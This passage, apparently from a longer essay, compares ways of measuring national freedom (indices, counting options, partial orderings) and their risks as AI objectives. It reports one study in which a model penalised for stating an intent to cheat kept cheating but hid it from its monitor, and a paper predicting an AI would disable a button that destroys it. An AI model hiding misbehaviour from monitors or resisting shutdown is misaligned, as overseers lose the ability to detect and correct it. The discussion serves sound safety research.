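A system meant to raise freedom across the world also needs a rule for averaging countries. Democracy Without Borders reports that Freedom House rated 89 of 208 countries and territories (43 per cent) Free in 2025, but only about a fifth of the world's people live in them. Similarly, Vásquez and colleagues calculate that 13.8 per cent of people live in the top quarter of jurisdictions in the *Human Freedom Index* and 39.4 per cent live in the bottom quarter.

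If every country counts equally, one point for Lesotho is worth as much as one point for India, which has about 600 times as many people. A system would then concentrate on small states, where a few laws and officials can change a score. If countries are weighted by population instead, the system would have reason to ignore small states or even harm them, because one extra point for India would outweigh the loss of every point Lesotho has. The weighted average could also rise without anyone becoming freer if fewer children were born in unfree countries.

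Maximising the share of people who live in Free countries would be worse still. The easiest way to do it is to get India the four more civil liberties points it needs to be rated Free, by whatever means. Improving the lives of people in North Korea would count for nothing, because the country is nowhere near a boundary between categories. Each of these rules has some moral appeal as a description of the world, but they differ far more as instructions, because following one means neglecting the people it gives no weight to.

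### Written principles without a score

Developers' guidelines for how their models should behave mention freedom often but assign it no number. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists values for a model to weigh when a request might do harm, including, in no particular order, political, religious and epistemic freedom, privacy, people's autonomy and the rule of law. It also sets a few absolute limits, including a ban on helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society.

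The constitution's tests for less extreme cases are whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. G's bargain fails at least the second test, whatever happens to tariffs. A model that followed the constitution would not need to calculate what the elections were worth to have grounds for refusing to help abolish them.

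The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec protects freedom partly by limiting the goals a model may pursue. Those goals must follow from legitimate instructions, and a model may not take it upon itself to enforce law or morality. The document also rules out using OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life, and tells the models to help people explore ideas, including controversial ones. A model that followed it would discuss how free Thailand is but would not set out on its own to raise the country's index score.

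These documents rest on contested priors too. An admirer of the mild unelected ruler could object that Anthropic's tests for legitimate power favour elections. An unranked list also leaves the weighing to the model, where outsiders can't inspect it, whereas anyone can read that Freedom House gives political rights 40 points. But written principles have the advantage of mostly governing what a model does, without requiring it to rank whole societies. A rule against helping to rig a vote applies in both Finland and H, and a model gains nothing by applying it in more countries.

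### An index as a warning

An index can still be useful to a system that isn't trying to raise it. MCC describes its own indicators as proxies, "not goals in themselves", and its board looks beyond them before choosing a country. Its Personal Freedom hurdle also sets a minimum. A government can't make up for failing it with low inflation and good trade policy, and it gains nothing on that indicator by scoring 50 instead of 26. A minimum reduces the temptation to trade one freedom for another, though governments still have an incentive to do just enough to pass.

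The best use of an index in an AI system is as an alarm. Designers could require a system that advises on economic reform to flag any proposal likely to lower a country's score on a Freedom House question or a V-Dem component, so that a person reviews it. In G's case, the system would flag the threat to elections even though the *Human Freedom Index* was rising. Users wouldn't have to agree on how much elections are worth, only that abolishing them deserves human attention. A false alarm would waste some of the reviewer's time, but a wrong weight in an objective would do much more harm. Separate indicators work better for this than totals, because gains in other freedoms can hide a collapse in one when they are added together.

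The alarm must not be part of the system's reward. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the penalty was strong enough, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A system penalised for every warning might likewise learn to describe its proposals in ways that trigger no warning.

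The scores are also published late. The figures behind the Personal Freedom hurdle for fiscal year 2026 describe 2023, so G could have been without elections for two years before anyone saw its scores fall. An alarm based only on the scores would mostly record damage already done. To prevent damage, the system or its overseers would have to apply the indicators' questions to a proposal before a government adopted it, and ask who could still vote, publish or go to court afterwards.

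## Avoiding the choice of weights: counting options and ranking by agreement

An alarm doesn't need weights because it only has to flag a loss. Ranking two countries seems to require them, since someone has to decide how much an election matters compared with a tax cut. Philosophers and economists have proposed two ways to avoid choosing weights. One is to count everything people are free to do and treat every option alike. The other is to keep several rival measures and rank two countries only when all of them give the same order.

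### Traffic lights and religion

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued against measuring freedom by counting in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979). He compared Britain with Albania, which had far fewer traffic lights but whose communist government had banned religion. Many people worship once a week at most, but drivers meet red lights several times a day, so anyone who adds up the acts each state prevents may have to call Albania the freer country. Taylor found this absurd and concluded that some freedoms matter more than others because they serve more important purposes, which would mean that a measure of freedom can't avoid weights.

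The result also depends on what one counts. In a post that the libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester quotes and answers, Matt Zwolinski discusses the philosopher Will Kymlicka's later version of the example. Counting every occasion on which the law stops somebody might give millions for red lights and far fewer for a ban on voting, while counting kinds of act gives one for each.

Doyle (2020), in *A Defense Against Attacks on Negative Liberty*, replies that Taylor miscounted, because religious freedom consists of many freedoms. A state that forced everyone to live as the Amish do would restrict their transport, clothing, work and schooling at every hour of the day. If people had to wait for a green light before every step, they might well give up their religious freedom to end that restriction. On this view, the ban on religion is worse because it prevents more actions.

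That works for a total ban but less well for a small one. Suppose one law closes every church for an hour a week and another closes enough car parks to prevent the same number of acts. Most people would mind the first law more. Doyle says that even casual worshippers fear where a loss of religious freedom may lead, but that fear wouldn't explain the difference if everyone knew no further restrictions would follow.

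Lester argues that we can tell that one country is freer than another without an exact unit, just as we can see that one object is bigger than another. In Lester's view, the size of an infringement depends on how much it matters to the victim. This deals with the traffic-light example by bringing back weights, now set by the victims, and someone still has to compare a driver's annoyance with a believer's distress.

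### Counting combinations of actions

The political philosopher Ian Carter, who wrote *A Measure of Freedom* (Carter 1999), is the best-known defender of measuring overall freedom. In an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter 2021), he argues that if freedom is valuable as such, and not only for the particular things it lets us do, it must make sense to ask how much of it someone has. The answer can't depend on how valuable the options are, or we would be measuring those other values instead of freedom.

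Carter counts combinations of actions that nobody prevents, rather than separate acts, and allows for how probable interference is. For example, if a day is divided into four periods, and a person can pray, drive or read in each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible days. A red light that rules out driving for one period leaves 54 of them, while a ban on prayer leaves only 16. By this count, the ban removes much more freedom, even from someone who would rarely have prayed.

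But the result changes if driving north, south, east and west count as four options.

| | Possible days | Left after one red light | Left after a ban on prayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving is one option | 81 | 54 | 16 |
| Driving is four options | 1,296 | 432 | 625 |

Now the red light counts as a greater loss of freedom than the ban. We have changed only how finely we describe driving, not the roads or the law. In *Bivalent Social Freedom*, a thesis that Carter co-supervised, Huseynli (2023) calls this the problem of indefinite subdivisions and lists similar problems with how we describe actions and how far we follow their effects.

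Carter's own metric relies on the physical dimension of action, so giving one movement four names doesn't turn it into four movements. That removes some of the arbitrariness but brings back a form of Taylor's complaint, because driving across a city takes up far more space than silent prayer, which takes up almost none.

Carter calls a concept value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms, and value-independent if we can justify the definition without appealing to ethics. He wants freedom to be value-free. The economist Robert Sugden objects that any way of measuring action depends on an evaluative perspective. Carter replies that this "might well be true" but only rules out value-independence, and he accepts that there may be ethical reasons for focusing on physical action. This is a good defence of the measure as political philosophy, but it doesn't help a developer who wants no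 contested prior, because people who reject those ethical reasons can also reject the metric.

Matthew Kramer rejects the pure count. He starts from the physical extent of available actions but multiplies it by factors that reflect how valuable the freedoms are. Carter thinks this confuses the amount of freedom with its worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Dworkin and the later John Rawls saw no need for an overall measure of freedom. They read demands for "more liberty" as demands for particular liberties, which they selected for the sake of other values.

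Carter's arguments have also had little effect on the people who compile indices. In 2010 he attended one of the workshops that led to the *Human Freedom Index* and criticised its organisers' assumptions about property. If freedom means only that nobody violates existing property rights, it can't also be a reason for having those rights. Carter recalls that many participants urged the group to "just get on with developing the index".

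### Three axioms that force counting

Economists have faced the same problem in ranking menus of options by the freedom of choice they offer. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that, under three plausible-looking assumptions, the only way to rank menus is to count the options on each, which they call the "naive principle."

Let A and B be sets of options drawn from a finite list. Write A ≽ B if A offers at least as much freedom of choice as B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ∼ B if they offer the same amount. The ranking must be transitive, so that A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. The axioms are:

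- **No choice:** all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because none of them offers a choice. For any x and y, {x} ∼ {y}.
- **More is better:** two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone. If x ≠ y, then {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

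The proof first shows that sets of equal size tie. Sets of one option tie by the no-choice axiom. Suppose that all sets of n options tie, and let A and B be sets of n + 1 options. If A and B share an option, removing it leaves two sets of n options, which tie, and by independence they still tie when the option is returned. If A and B share nothing, let C be A with one option replaced by one from B. C shares an option with A and another with B, so it ties with both, and A ties with B by transitivity.

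The last step is to show that a larger set always ranks higher. Let B be any set, b an option in B, and x a new option. Since more is better, {b, x} ≻ {b}. Adding the rest of B to both sides, one option at a time, gives B ∪ {x} ≻ B by independence, so each extra option increases freedom. If A is larger than B, some subset of A is the same size as B and ties with it. Adding the remaining options in A to that subset increases freedom, so A ranks above B.

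The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores their quality. It seems odd to say that someone choosing between three things she finds bad, awful and gruesome is as free as someone choosing between three she finds good, excellent and superb, and that a fourth dreadful option would make her freer. The same problem arises with the no-choice axiom, which implies that someone the state assigns to the job she would have chosen anyway is as free as someone it sends to a mine she dreads. The proof needs this axiom as a starting point, so it doesn't work if we deny that the two are equally free.

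Independence is also open to doubt. By the no-choice axiom, a town with only a train and a town with only a blue bus offer equal freedom of travel. If each town adds a red bus, independence implies that the town with a train and a bus still offers no more freedom than the town with two buses. Most people would disagree, because the two buses are nearly the same option. To fix this, we would have to say how different two options must be to count separately, which is the same problem we had with dividing up driving.

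Carter would answer Sen by separating how much freedom people have from how much good it does them in terms of other values. The miner may have as much freedom, but of a less valuable kind. Carter also thinks the axioms conflate freedom, choice and freedom of choice. A person with only one option has no choice, but may still be free to take it. Carter's distinction between the amount of freedom and its value is useful, but a user of a liberty index probably wants to know both, and combining them requires a weight.

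*Ranking Opportunity Sets* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 1994) characterises rankings of sets of options that reflect people's preferences as well as their freedom of choice, and that may leave some pairs of sets unranked. This suits a single person choosing between sets of options. Believers, drivers and union members in the same country want different things, so anyone ranking countries this way would have to choose whose preferences to use.

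These menus also don't fully capture political liberty. Ryan (2012) points out in *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides, that the approach takes the list of options as given and so ignores negative freedom. For example, it doesn't record whether a landslide or the police closed a road.

### AI objectives that count what people can achieve

Some researchers want to use a measure of this kind as an AI system's objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham 2025) and its successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham 2026), propose AI systems that try to increase people's power to achieve whatever they might want. Such a system considers a wide range of possible goals, without guessing which ones people actually have, and estimates how likely each person would be to achieve each goal if they tried.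 The estimate allows for human mistakes and for how other people will probably behave.

In its simplest form, a person's power is

power = log₂ (sum of the squared probabilities of achieving each possible goal).

Someone who can choose between k goals and be sure of achieving any of them has log₂ k bits of power, so two certain options give 1 bit and four give 2. The measure favours reliable options by squaring each goal's chance of success before adding them up. If each of four goals has only a 50 per cent chance of success, the squares add up to 1 and the person has 0 bits. The 2026 paper also discounts goals that take longer to reach.

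Heitzig and Potham then combine power across people in a way that favours those with the least, and across time so that the system doesn't sacrifice the future for the present. The system tends to pick actions that increase the total but doesn't fully maximise it. They give a good reason for this restraint: the metric will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and all-out maximisation could ruin them, which is the danger behind Goodhart's law.

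The 2025 paper tests the idea in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. The robot treats every open square as a place the human might want to reach. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a system can learn to help without knowing the person's goal. The experiment doesn't test how the system would weigh one person's power against another's, because it included only one person. The 2026 paper adds proofs and predictions but no experiments. It predicts, for example, that the system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because permanently losing its help would reduce their power.

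Heitzig and Potham are open about their value choices. In the 2026 paper, they derive their formulas from axioms and leave six parameters that they call normative, for things such as patience, reliability and inequality. They concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, that someone has to choose the possible goals, and that questions about who counts as human will arise.

The inequality parameter, ξ (the Greek letter xi), is a weight, just like the weights in a liberty index. The 2025 paper sets it to 1 so that no gain by one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options, but gains by two others can. Suppose three people have two options each. If the system leaves one person with a single option and gives the other two five options each, the total goes up. The 2026 paper proves that the protection holds against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who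 start with two options each, so protecting one person against gains by everyone else on Earth would take a ξ of about 33.

Another axiom treats all possible goals alike, so the metric also depends on how options are divided. Suppose a robot can open only one of two doors. One leads to a chapel, which the robot's map divides into four squares, and the other to a garage, which the map divides into six. The robot will tend to open the garage. If the designer halves the width of the chapel's squares, the chapel will have 16 and the robot will tend to open that door instead. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem. The 2025 paper warns that treating single states of the world as goals works badly as the model becomes more detailed, and the 2026 paper lists the level of detail and the choice of goals among the things that could go wrong.

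The measure can also count abolishing an election as empowering people. Suppose two parties each have an even chance of winning, and the only goals considered are that one or the other governs. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so each voter has about a 50 per cent chance of getting either result. The squares of these probabilities add up to ½, which gives −1 bit. If one party then seizes power for good, the probabilities become 1 and 0, their squares add up to 1, and every voter's measured power rises to 0 bits because the outcome is now certain.

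The full metric might still oppose the coup, since a government that nobody can remove may block many other goals. The 2026 paper also mentions in a footnote the option of measuring the power of groups. A majority acting together can choose either party, which gives it 1 bit of power that it would lose in the coup. But somebody would then have to decide which groups to include and how much their power counts, and a person who cares only about non-interference may not want to include any.

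The mild unelected ruler's subjects would score well on the individual metric because it depends on what the ruler is likely to do. Republicans would want it to depend on what the ruler could do.

### Ranking only where the indices agree

Sen argued that when several reasonable criteria conflict, we can keep the comparisons on which they agree and leave the rest open. The result is a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Applied to liberty, this means one country would count as freer than another only if it scored at least as high on every accepted index and higher on at least one.

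The table applies this to seven countries, using scores from Freedom House, V-Dem's Liberal Democracy index and the *Human Freedom Index*. The last column gives the ranks the Cato Institute published in December 2025.

| | Freedom House, 2025 | V-Dem, 2025 | *Human Freedom Index*, 2023 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81 | 0.57 | 15th |
| South Africa | 81 | 0.63 | 71st |
| Lesotho | 67 | 0.51 | 97th |
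| India | 62 | 0.26 | 110th |
| Thailand | 33 | Just below the middle | 90th |
| Turkey | 32 | Lowest 30% | 144th |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | Lowest 10% | 148th |

Seven countries make 21 pairs, and the rule ranks 18 of them. The three it leaves open are:

- **The United States and South Africa.** V-Dem and the *Human Freedom Index* disagree about which is freer.
- **Lesotho and Thailand.** Freedom House and V-Dem favour Lesotho, while the *Human Freedom Index* places Thailand seven ranks higher.
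- **India and Thailand.** India leads by 29 points at Freedom House but is 20 places lower on the *Human Freedom Index*, so V-Dem's scores can't settle the matter.

Lesotho ranks above India on all three indices, so ranking by agreement keeps the comparison that India's advisers found absurd. Some of the other 18 rankings are less certain. V-Dem's range for the United States starts at 0.51, which is Lesotho's score. Thailand leads Turkey by a single point at Freedom House, and Turkey is only four places above Saudi Arabia on the *Human Freedom Index*. A user who required a clear lead on every index would also leave those three pairs unranked.

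The same rule works within one index if the user accepts a range of weights. For example, economic freedom might count for anything from 30 to 50 per cent of the *Human Freedom Index*. Poland scores higher than Singapore if the weight is 30 per cent but lower if it is 50 per cent, so the rule leaves them unranked. Chile ranks above Thailand at every weight because it scores higher on both personal and economic freedom. This approach suits the weak reading of neutrality.

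Choosing which indices to admit is a judgement, and it can decide the result. South Africa ranks above the United States if the *Human Freedom Index* is left out, and below it if V-Dem is left out. Adding an index can remove the ranking between two countries, though it can't reverse it. If India's government sponsored an index that put India ahead of Lesotho, admitting it would leave that pair unranked, so anyone able to publish an index could block a comparison they disliked. A user could require published data and a stated definition of freedom, but a biased index might meet both conditions.

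Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the *Human Freedom Index* takes much of its data from V-Dem. But there may be a better reason than shared data to expect agreement. Carter suspects that rival ideas of freedom would lead to quite similar indices if researchers measured them properly, and doubts that negative and republican freedom would need different ones. The existing indices only partly fit this view. They agree on most pairs in the table, but the mild unelected ruler's country would stay unranked against the United States, because only the *Human Freedom Index* would put it ahead.

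The rule is practical for an AI system that answers questions, which can tell a user that all three indices rate South Africa above India but differ on whether South Africa rates above the United States. The rule is riskier as an objective. Suppose a system may recommend a policy only if all three scores rise. It would reject abolishing elections in exchange for better courts in country G, where two scores would fall. But it would recommend the same bargain in country H, where all three would rise, even though H's people would lose elections that they might later have made fair.
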